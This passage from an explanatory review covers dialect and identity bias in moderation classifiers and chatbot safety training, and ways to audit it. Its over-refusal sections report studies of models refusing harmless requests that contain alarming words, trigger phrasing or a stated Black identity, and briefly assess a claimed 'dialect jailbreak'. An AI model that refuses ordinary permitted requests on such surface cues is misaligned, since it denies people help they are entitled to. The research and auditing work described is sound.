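All 17 models also scored the AAE versions of the answers lower than the originals. This may reflect the translation more than the dialect, since AAE speakers had rated the output of one of the two sets of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of original AAE texts and human translations into standard English. Nine models scored the AAE text significantly higher and six scored it significantly lower. Perhaps many reward models score translations lower in either direction. This test also has a weakness, because the pairs had no prompts and reward models normally score answers to a prompt.

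Sometimes language models, rather than people, compare the answers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. They used 2,019 pairs, which also make up most of the human-written set above. The models rated the AAE tweets worse, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together, though not consistently in other versions of Llama. A model that judges two answers side by side might have the same bias. But chatbots rarely answer in AAE, so it is unclear how often this would affect their training.

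### Benchmarks for over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers need harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, name XSTest as the first test suite designed for this. It has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, because a model that never refused anything would otherwise get a perfect score. OR-Bench has 80,000 seemingly toxic prompts generated by language models. Researchers often use its hard subset of about 1,300 harmless prompts that even strong models tend to refuse.

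The refusal rates on these benchmarks don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary users. The prompts are harmless, but the benchmark designers chose them because they look dangerous, so they are no more typical of ordinary requests than a sample chosen by a blocklist. The rates are more useful for comparing two versions of a model.

### Training a model to refuse on one word

Kim and Kim (2026) ran the closest test of the link between words and refusals in *Refuse without Refusal*. They started with 256 harmful requests, each paired with an answer explaining why the request was dangerous. They made five versions of this training set, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, they added a standard refusal sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", only to the answers whose requests contained the chosen word. That changed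 about 51 answers per version.

Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions, and tested it on 50 harmless questions for each word. The table shows the share of these questions that the model answered.

| Word in the harmless question | No refusal sentences in training | Refusal sentence tied to another word | Refusal sentence tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
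| drug | 80% | 80–86% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 80–86% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 64–70% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88–90% | 72% |

For every word, the model answered the fewest questions when training had tied the refusal sentence to that word. But the effects are small. With 50 questions per word, the drop for "kill" from 82% to 76% is three questions. Most of the drop for "money" happened whichever word was tied to the refusal sentence, so little of it was specific to "money".

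As with a blocklist, a word in the request determines whether the refusal sentence is added. But every request in the experiment was harmful, and even the answers without the sentence discouraged the request. A real blocklist would also attach refusals to harmless requests, which would probably make the effect stronger.

Kim and Kim's main experiment suggests why standard refusals cause trouble. They varied the answers to all 256 harmful requests and measured how many of XSTest's safe prompts the model then answered.

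| Answers to harmful requests in training | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% |
| Refusal sentence in 15 different wordings, then explanation | 55% |
| Explanation only | 71% |
| Explanation that names the specific danger | 80% |

Even a friendly opening did almost as much damage as a refusal, so the fixed wording seems to matter more than its meaning. A model can learn to produce the same opening whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, but an explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal depends on what the person asked. The improvement came with a small reduction in safety. On two sets of harmful requests, the model complied with 2% of each when trained with refusal sentences, and with 4% and 5% when trained on the most specific explanations.

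### Adding one word to a harmless prompt

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how finished models react to individual words. For Qwen3.5-4B, they recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer. They compared prompts ending in a harm-related word, such as "bomb", with the same prompts ending in a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden". They used the average difference between the two states as a direction, then could measure how far any other word moved the model's internal state along that direction.

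The researchers added each of 71,583 words to 40 harmless prompts. The words that pushed the model furthest towards refusal were mostly sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes. They then added ten of the highest-ranked words, one at a time, to 20 new prompts that the model almost never refused. These words raised the refusal rate by about 37 percentage points compared with matched neutral words. The model refused between 26% and 58% of the time, depending on the word.

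One of the ten words was "antisemitic", which people often use to complain about hatred.

This looks like the behaviour of a model trained on a blocklist, but it isn't evidence that one was used. Zhang and colleagues used the CMU list only to highlight words in a chart, and they acknowledge not having shown that safety training created the sensitivity. A model might learn some of it before safety training, from the contexts in which these words appear in ordinary text.

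The altered prompts may also no longer have been harmless. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request. If someone asks for a short story and then adds "pornographic", a refusal may reflect a reasonable guess about what they want.

A more natural experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models had refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Another language model judged that only 61% of the rewritten prompts still made the same request, but even among those, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points.

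### Harmless wording inside harmful requests

A chatbot can learn the wrong cues for refusal even when every training label is correct. Suppose the training data pairs a refusal with a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The refusal is correct, but the request contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such harmless wording a refusal trigger. Refusal triggers resemble the seed words that misled topic classifiers, except that here the labels are right.

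To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, removing the harm and keeping everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. They also made looser versions, the loosest of which could drop any detail of the original. In that version, the filing cabinet request became a question about obtaining documents safely from an office.

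They then trained models to minimise

α × (error on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests paired with helpful answers).

With α = 1, the model trains only on refusals, while with α = 0.2 the harmless examples get most of the weight. The next table shows how often the models refused the harmless rewrites. The Llama 3 model had been modified to refuse very little. The training for Llama 2 put a short agreeable opening before each refusal, which was meant to make refusals harder to bypass.

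| Model | Harmless request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Close rewrite | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 | Loosest version | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |
| Llama 2 | Close rewrite | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 | Loosest version | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

The results for Llama 3 at α = 1 are little evidence about triggers, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything. The last column is more informative. Refusals of the close rewrites rose by 68 points for Llama 3, compared with 43 for the loosest versions. For Llama 2, the increases were 45 and 29 points. Refusal rates rose more for harmless requests that kept more of the harmful request's wording.

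Xue and colleagues also examined Llama 2's internal states on general user requests. The harmless requests it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed the similarity without changing it.

No word list is known to have shaped the training data for these experiments. But if a developer used one to find harmful requests, those requests would also bring in words that often appear near the listed ones, as the sexist tweets brought in "football". A model could then learn to treat these words as cues for refusal.

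#### The repair and its cost

The repair uses the harmless rewrites as training examples, each paired with a helpful answer. The same filing cabinet then appears in training once with a refusal and once with help, so it no longer predicts a refusal. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The results for Llama 3 are below.

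| Test | Before safety training | With general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| General user requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless part of JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
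| *Harmful requests not refused* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful part of JailbreakBench | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples clearly did better on harmless requests. Xue and colleagues write that these examples brought refusals below the level before safety training, but their figures for this model show refusals above that level on all five tests. The model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

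The comparison also makes the repair look more effective than it is. A model trained on thousands of ordinary instructions should not refuse 96% of school maths problems, so something probably went wrong with the Alpaca setup. A fairer comparison uses the looser rewrites as the harmless training examples. The model trained on those refused 55% to 60% of the general user requests, compared with 21% when trained on the close rewrites. This is good evidence that the wording has to match closely.

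Training on matched examples also makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the share it didn't refuse rose from 1.4% with general examples to 8.0% with matched ones. When the researchers trained the same model by reinforcement learning, the share rose more, from 8% to 25%. A harmful request and its matched harmless one differ by only a few words, so a model that learns to answer the harmless one will sometimes answer the harmful one. The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so these figures don't show whether the answers would help someone with bad intentions.

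The repair would fail if the blocklist that caused the problem also labelled the new examples, because a harmless rewrite that kept a listed word would get another refusal. Xue and colleagues avoided this by relying on GPT-4o's judgement, but if GPT-4o wrongly refuses a certain kind of harmless request, that kind never enters the repair set.

### Stated identity and dialect

Unlike the experiments so far, which changed the request, Haq and Saldías (2026, *Dialect vs Demographics*) kept the task the same and changed what the prompt revealed about the user. They gave two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography but gave the instruction in AAE or Singlish,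 the colloquial English of Singapore. Control prompts had neither a biography nor a dialect instruction.

Qwen never refused. The table shows Gemma's results for 2,201 prompts in each condition. A hard refusal states that the model can't or won't answer. A soft refusal avoids the task in another way, usually by asking for the full prompt.

| Signal of identity | Soft refusals | Number of hard refusals |
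|---|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 28.6% | 7 |
| States that the user is White | 20.0% | 15 |
| States that the user is Singaporean | 18.5% | 6 |
| Instruction in AAE | 5.3% | 3 |
| Plain control | 4.3% | 5 |
| Instruction in Singlish | 0.7% | 2 |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect sharply lowers refusals, and call this a "dialect jailbreak". Whether that is true depends on the comparison:

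- **AAE against a stated Black identity:** Soft refusals were 23 points lower with AAE. But the AAE prompt also had no biography, so two things changed at once.
- **AAE against a stated White identity:** The rate was 15 points lower, with the same problem.
- **AAE against the plain control:** The rate was one point *higher*. That is 21 more prompts out of 2,201, which could easily be chance.
- **Singlish against the plain control:** The rate was nearly four points lower, and this difference is too large to be chance.

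So leaving out the biography lowered refusals, and AAE did not. The study's statistical analysis obscures this because it counts the plain control as an "implicit" signal that the user is White and groups it with the two dialects. Its main estimate for "implicit dialect" compares the plain control with a stated White identity, and neither involves dialect.

Singlish may have had a real effect, but each dialect had only one instruction. The Singlish instruction was to write "one short sentence answer", which may just have been clearer. No native speakers wrote the dialect prompts, and the AAE one contains a garbled phrase.

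The difference between a stated Black and a stated White identity is much better evidence of bias, because those prompts differed by a single word. Haq and Saldías propose that a safety filter caused the difference, but this is less clear. Soft refusals made up 98% of the total, and the task consisted of unfinished sentences such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", so it was natural for a model to ask for the rest. Why Gemma asked Black users more often remains unexplained. However, hard refusals, which are more typical of safety training, were rare, and they were most common for the stated White identity. No word list is known to have shaped either model's refusals.

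### How much identity matters beside the model and the task

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared the effect of identity with other causes of refusal. They tested 16 models on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. The prompts named one of 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person", and came in nine wordings. No word list is known to have shaped the models' refusals.

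The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. Average refusal rates were 1.4% for the logic task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, rates ranged from zero for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama2-13B.

Refusal rates still varied with the persona's identity. Averaged over models and the two sensitive tasks, the rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a White one, about 8% for transgender and Muslim personas, and 4.3% for "a man". The high rate for White personas suggests that the models reacted to any mention of race, not only mentions of minorities. In the study's regression, the odds of refusal were about 1.5 times as high for a Black persona as for a White one, and 64 times as high for the offensiveness task as for the logic task.

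The prompts required the model to predict how a member of a group would judge a text, so the persona was not the user. A model that declines to guess what a Black person finds offensive may be avoiding a stereotype, and the refusal is weak evidence of how it treats Black users.

The method for counting refusals may also have inflated the rates. The researchers matched the start of each answer against a list of phrases that included "no," "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If a prompt asked whether a Black person would call a text offensive, an answer beginning "No, a Black person would probably..." would have counted as a refusal even though it answered the question.

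## How audits find where a bias entered

Annotators' habits, the pretraining data or a badly chosen threshold can each make a system over-block a group, with the same error rates a keyword blocklist would produce. Auditors who find over-blocking therefore need separate evidence that a blocklist caused it.

Most audits show that a bias exists but not where it entered, usually because outsiders can't see the training data. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, had only the scores that five commercial services returned. The table below orders the main tests by how much they can establish about the cause.

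| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | Natural text with reliable labels | The system makes more mistakes on one group's text |
| Templates with swapped words | The system's scores | A particular word changes the score |
| Contrast pairs | Harmful and harmless uses of the same words | The system can't tell the two uses apart |
| Agreement with a list | The suspected list | The system's verdicts resemble the list's |
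| Retraining | The list, the training data and the means to train | The list caused part of the error |

### Error rates by group

The auditor collects ordinary text from each group, has people judge whether it is harmful, and compares the classifier's false positive rates and the shares of harmful text it misses. It helps to repeat the comparison at many thresholds. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested many thresholds on a toxicity classifier with no documented link to a blocklist. The false positive rate was higher for African American English than for Standard American English at every threshold except the extremes, so moving the threshold would not have removed the gap.

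As with the AAE tweets, biased labels in the test set can hide wrongful flags, and the groups may write about different things.

Small samples can show gaps between dialects that don't exist. Suppose a system has a true false positive rate of 10% for each of ten dialects, and the auditor tests 100 harmless texts in each. By chance, some dialects will come out well below 10% and others well above. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this and calculated the average gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst results.

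| Number of groups | 50 texts each | 100 texts each | 400 texts each | 800 texts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Auditors often express uncertainty with a bootstrap interval. They repeatedly draw new samples from their data, recalculate the gap each time, and report the range that holds 95% of the results. This doesn't work for the gap between the best and worst groups, which can never be negative. In simulations with ten groups, the interval never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of ten points only 64% to 76% of the time.

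A permutation test works better. The auditor shuffles the verdicts among the groups, keeping each group's size fixed, and records the gap after each shuffle. The average of these gaps is the gap expected from chance alone.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that other common measures of disparity are inflated too. For the variance between groups, the inflation has a simple form:

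expected variance of the measured rates = true variance + average sampling variance.

With 100 texts per group and a rate of 10%, the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.0009, which is a standard deviation of three percentage points. Ten groups that the system treats identically will seem to differ by about that much. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of this sampling variance from the measured variance between groups. If the auditor also wants a bootstrap interval, the estimate needs a further correction because resampling adds more noise. On a standard dataset of adults' incomes, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

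Collecting more text is a better way to reduce the noise than dropping the smallest groups, which would exclude people the audit may most need to protect. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, at a baseline error rate of 10%, an audit needs about 200 texts per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is ten percentage points higher, and about 800 per group to detect a five-point difference.

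### Templates with swapped words

Swapping a word, such as "gay" for "straight", isolates the word's effect on the score but doesn't show how the system learned to react to it.

The size of the effect also depends on how the sentence is worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, trained a toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, whose labels are not known to come from a word list. They wrote 43 rewordings of five templates from Dixon and colleagues' updated test set, keeping much the same meaning. For example, they changed "is a" to "can be described as a". Other specialists checked the new versions.

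The rewording lowered the false positive equality difference from 7.7 to 5.8 and raised the false negative equality difference from 1.2 to 2.8. In one of the five templates, identity terms affected false positives more than false negatives before the rewording and less afterward. A single template supplied 95% of the sentences, so the overall figures mostly describe that template.

Auditors who swap words only in harmless sentences can also miss an overcorrection. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) examined a toxicity classifier that its developers had trained to rely less on identity terms. The classifier still relied on them heavily, but as evidence *against* toxicity. It could correctly label "I am a gay man" as non-toxic and still fail to flag an attack on gay men.

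### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair keeps the sensitive word and changes how the writer uses it. This kind of test is modeled on HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. It has 29 tests, each for one kind of hateful or harmless statement. The hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights" both contain "queer", so a blocklist gives them the same label and must get one wrong.

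Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial services and two classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets. Word lists had selected all of the Davidson tweets and some of the Founta tweets, and people then labelled both sets. All four systems labelled most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful, getting only about 18% to 40% right, and the commercial services did worst. Yet they handled harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly.

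A system that had only relearned a list of slurs and swear words would have failed both tests. Sabadin and colleagues offer a more likely explanation, that training data contain plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. This shortage can arise because a list was used to select the sample or because reclaimed slurs are rare anyway, and contrast pairs can't distinguish between these causes.

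Good results on a contrast-pair test can mislead if the system has trained on similar pairs. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained a classifier on HateCheck cases. It improved mainly on similar tests and did worse on other hate speech data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) deliberately trains a guard model on pairs in which terms such as "chlorine gas" and "firearm" appear in both harmful and harmless requests. This is a sensible way to stop a model from learning keywords, but it makes a contrast-pair test less informative about how the model handles unfamiliar text.

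The same text can mean different things depending on context outside it. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which a child might receive from an adult stranger or from a sibling planning a surprise. They know of no public test set with such pairs.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues also ran the largest of these contrast tests. Gabriel Sabadin and Nicola Harding founded Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Sarah Kingston is a senior advisor to the company. All three therefore have a stake in their argument that moderation should focus on behaviour instead of vocabulary. They did not test any Tuteliq products, and they released their code and results.

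They combined HateCheck with *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. One of the five systems was a blocklist made from HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of offensive words. The others were a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model. The researchers don't report that a word list was used to produce the training labels for these four.

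The test compares harmless statements that resemble hate, such as counter-speech, with hateful statements that contain no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. For each system and language, the researchers measured how well the scores ranked the hateful statements above the harmless ones. They compared the result with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful statements and their accuracy on harmless ones.

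The systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers had called 55% of the harmless statements hateful, and the fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. In English, the blocklist did worse than guessing, flagging 53% of the harmless statements and only 39% of the hateful ones.

The test is designed to be hard for any system that relies on keywords, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversation. The guard models were also used outside their intended purpose, which is checking requests to chatbots. But native speakers scored at least 0.85 out of 1 in every language except French, so most of the statements were clear enough to people.

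The results for Hindi show why false positives alone are a poor measure of fairness.

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hateful missed | Hindi: harmless flagged | Hindi: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex blocklist | 53% | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% | 20% | 77% |
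| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 57% | 40% |

The Hindi in the test suite is in Latin letters, as many people write it online, but HurtLex's Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, so the blocklist matched none of it. The blocklist and all three guard models largely failed to recognise hate written in romanised Hindi. They also flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language, so an audit of false positives alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated.

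For the larger Qwen3Guard, the rates of missed hate in Hindi and English differed by 69 points, well above the 24 points that chance alone could produce. The chance figure is that high because only about 20 templates generated each language's hateful statements, and a system tends to get all the sentences from one template right or all of them wrong. Adding more sentences from the same templates would have lowered it only slightly.

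An audit can't identify a word list just by finding that a filter misses less hate in languages where it flags more harmless text. The blocklist showed this pattern (a correlation of −0.91) because it covered some languages much better than others. The toxicity classifier showed a similar pattern (−0.73) because its typical score for harmless statements ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold was strict in some languages and lax in others.

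### Agreement with a known list

An auditor can look for a particular list's influence by running the list and the system on the same texts and counting how often their results match. But the two may agree only because they target the same subject, as may be the case with the Shutterstock list and the guard models.

Simple overlap also depends on how much each system flags. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison, Perspective flagged 459 sentences and the profanity-check classifier flagged 2,155. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but Perspective flagged only about 19% of the sentences that profanity-check flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that arises because both systems flag text on the same subject.

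A blocklist's odd entries would give better evidence that a system's bias came from that list. Hatebase, for example, contains "pancake", and a system has no obvious reason to treat "pancake" as more harmful than "waffle". If it does, and also treats many of the list's other harmless entries as more harmful than similar words, the match can't be explained by the list and the system both dealing with hate speech.

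This comparison would mainly detect labels that were assigned by a keyword list. When the list selects the sample but people label it, the list's odd entries may even become signs of harmless text, as "bird" apparently did for the classifier trained by Davidson and colleagues.

### Retraining without the list's influence

The most direct way to test whether the list caused the over-blocking is to retrain the same model without the list's influence, keeping everything else the same, including the amount of data, and see whether the over-blocking falls. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tested ways of filtering the Founta tweets down to a third, and compared the resulting classifiers with one trained on a random third. Without that control, an effect of having less data could be mistaken for an effect of the filtering. The study also measured how strongly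 the toxicity labels correlated with certain words before and after filtering, which shows whether a repair has changed the data at all.

A repair can change the data and still leave the bias in the model. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) studied tasks that involved no blocklist, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Single words should not settle the answer, but in one dataset "nobody" appeared in 2,368 pairs labelled "contradiction" and only 13 with another label. The researchers gave more weight to the rare combinations of word and label, which reduced the imbalance for thousands of words at once.

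They then compared each model's accuracy on test examples where a word appeared with its usual label and examples where it appeared with an unusual one. A model that had not learned the association should do equally well on both. After reweighting, fine-tuned models still did significantly better on examples with the usual label in two of three datasets. Small networks trained from scratch did so in all three, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

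One possible reason is that balancing single words made two-word phrases less balanced. In the dataset with "nobody", the average imbalance for phrases rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A safety team could similarly balance "queer" but leave "queer people" strongly associated with the harmful label. So if over-blocking persists after this kind of repair, the blocklist could still be the source of the bias.

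Because retraining a large model is expensive, *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates how much each stage of training contributed to a model's behaviour without retraining it. The estimates correlated highly with the results of actual retraining in tests that included identity terms in Civil Comments. No blocklist is known to have set the labels in that dataset. The method could point to a stage that used blocklist labels, but it would not separate their effect from that of other labels in the same stage.

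### An audit plan for a team with full access

Suppose a team found half of its training posts by searching for listed words and drew the rest at random. It then used the list to label every post. The team has the list, the labels and the classifier, and users in group B complain that their posts are wrongly flagged.

1. Turn off any run-time blocklist and resubmit the posts in the complaints. If the flags disappear, the classifier didn't cause them.
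2. Compare the labels with the list. In the two-group example, correct labels would have a correlation of 0.34 with the list, and list-made labels have a correlation of 1. A fairly high correlation proves little, because listed words often do appear in harmful posts, but a complete absence of exceptions is hard to explain any other way.
3. Build a test set without using the list. Draw random posts from both groups and have people who know each group's language judge them in context. About 800 harmless posts per group would be a reasonable start. Harmful posts are harder to find. If 2% of posts are harmful, finding 200 means reading about 10,000 per group, so the team may need to add posts that users have reported and give the results for those separately.
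4. Write contrast pairs for the listed words, and test the list's odd entries against similar unlisted words. Keep all of these out of the training data. Existing sets, such as the one that Chance and Chang used, may be too small for this.
5. Train three versions of the classifier on equal numbers of posts, several times each, and compare them on the test set.

The results of the last step might look like this (the figures are made up).

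| Training data | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts, list-made labels | 1% | 8% | 40% |
| Original posts, labelled by people | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Random posts, labelled by people | 1% | 2% | 35% |

Replacing the labels cuts the gap between the groups from seven points to three, and replacing the posts as well cuts it to one. The blocklist had no part in the third version, so the remaining one-point gap must come from something else, such as the annotators, the pretraining data or real differences between the posts.

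The team should be less sure of the smaller steps. With 800 harmless posts per group, two points is only 16 posts, and repeated training runs of the same version could differ by that much. The third version also misses more harmful posts than the second, because random posts contain few examples of harm. Given these results, the team should have people relabel its existing posts before it considers dropping the keyword search.

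## Relabelling the data and what it achieves

The easiest place to start relabelling is the posts that the list marked as harmful. The two-group example has 1,122 of them. If people read these posts and judge each one correctly, they remove the harmful label from 882 harmless posts, including 784 from group B, and leave it on 240. These posts are 6% of the total, and relabelling them corrects 85% of the wrong labels.

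The remaining 160 wrong labels are on harmful posts that contain no listed word. These posts are among the 18,878 that the list marked harmless, so someone who checks 1,000 of those 18,878 at random will find about eight wrong labels.

| | List-made labels | After checking the marked posts | After also checking 1,000 unmarked posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts read | 0 | 1,122 | 2,122 |
| Group A's harmless posts labelled harmful | 98 | 0 | 0 |
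| Group B's harmless posts labelled harmful | 784 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful posts labelled harmless | 160 | 160 | about 152 |

The 160 missed posts also affect how a classifier treats the listed words. After people have checked the marked posts, 21% of the posts with a listed word are labelled harmful, and none of the others are. A classifier can fit these labels by learning that a post must contain a listed word to be harmful. It would no longer flag every post with a listed word, but it would flag only posts that contain one, and group B writes four times as many of these as group A.

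Real readers also make mistakes, but only on the posts flagged by the list, since they see no others. Suppose they wrongly confirm the harmful label on one harmless post in ten. That leaves about 78 wrong labels in group B and 10 in group A. Both groups have far fewer wrong labels than before, but group B's error rate is still about eight times group A's.

### Relabelling tweets by translating them

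Xuhui Zhou and colleagues compared relabelling with automatic repairs in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They used the Founta tweets without the spam, which left 32,000 toxic tweets and 54,000 harmless ones. People had labelled every tweet in the original dataset, and word lists had helped choose an eighth of them.

One automatic repair, debiased training, trains two classifiers together. A simple one sees only a known source of bias, such as how many swear words, slurs and identity terms a tweet contains. The full one reads the whole tweet. For each label, training combines their probabilities into the score

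log p + g × log b,

where p comes from the full classifier, b from the simple one, and g is a learned weight that sets how far to trust the simple one. Since the simple classifier already accounts for the listed words, the full one gains less by relying on them. The researchers then discard the simple classifier and use the full one alone.

Another repair is to filter the training data. The researchers tracked how confident a classifier was in each tweet's label during training. In one version, they then trained a new classifier on only the third of the tweets with the lowest confidence.

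The relabelling targeted African American English (AAE). A dialect model classed 8,260 of the toxic tweets as AAE. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, translated each of these into white-aligned English after seeing four example translations. If a classifier trained on the original or the translated tweets labelled the translation harmless, the original tweet was relabelled harmless too. This changed 954 labels, or 12%.

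| Training data or method | Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 92.3 |
| Debiased against listed words | 11.2% | 44.6% | Not reported | 86.9 |
| Debiased against dialect | Not reported | Not reported | 16.1% | 92.3 |
| Random third | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% | 92.2 |
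| Hardest third | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 92.6 |
| Easiest third | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 91.9 |
| Relabelled by translation | Not reported | Not reported | 12.7% | 91.6 |

Debiased training made the biggest difference to swearing, but accuracy fell considerably, from 94.2% to 90.4%. Together with the F1 scores, this drop implies that the classifier caught about 9% fewer toxic tweets. The hardest third did better than the random third in every column with almost no loss of accuracy, although it barely helped with swear words.

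The study also reports false positive rates for tweets containing slurs, including reclaimed ones, but the sample appears too small for these rates to be of much use. They are consistent with a test set of only 14 harmless tweets in this category, of which the original classifier flagged 12 and the best repaired version flagged 10.

Relabelling gave the lowest false positive rate for AAE. It also did best on 12,000 tweets whose writers had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African Americans and 7.2% of tweets by white people. Relabelling lowered these rates to 10.6% and 6.9%. Training on the hardest third also lowered both rates but left the gap almost unchanged, at 5.3 percentage points. If African Americans wrote about 9% of these tweets, in line with their share of the survey, relabelling led to roughly 20 fewer of their tweets being flagged.

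Zhou and colleagues concluded that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels. The result is encouraging, but the experiment favoured relabelling because the procedure could only remove toxic labels from AAE tweets, so some drop in flags was almost guaranteed. Relabelling removed 954 toxic labels, and removing the same number from AAE tweets at random would have been a useful control. The researchers also read 50 of the relabelled tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes, which suggests that around 150 of the 954 were wrong.

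The automatic repairs were also tested on the Davidson tweets, which were all collected by searching for listed words. Debiased training seemed to raise the false positive rate from 64% to 73% for swear words and from 25% to 29% for identity terms. But these rates are consistent with test sets of only 11 and 28 harmless tweets, respectively, so each increase may come from a single tweet. Filtering failed because 99.7% of the easiest tweets were toxic. A sample chosen by word list can contain too few harmless tweets to repair a classifier or to check the repair.

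### Objections to judging a translation

Translation can remove the words the classifier reacts to. In one published example, GPT-3 replaced the N-word with "guy", and in another it dropped "yo ass". The classifier's output may have changed because the swearing was gone, not because it handled the dialect any better. If a removed word was meant as an insult, the translation also hid the harm.

The method also makes white-aligned English the standard, because an AAE tweet counts as harmless only if its translation does. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) objects to systems that translate AAE before a model reads it, because doing so erases the dialect without removing the model's bias against it. This objection is weaker for relabelling, since the original tweet stays in the training data, but the tweet's label still comes from a judgement about the translation's wording.

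Zhou and colleagues warned against using their method in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and it could add toxic language of its own. Newer models translate better. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Gemini 3 Flash translated about 17,500 tweets, and three native speakers checked 2,000 of them. All three gave the same answer about whether the meaning had survived in 91% of cases. (That measures how often the speakers agreed, not how many translations they approved.)

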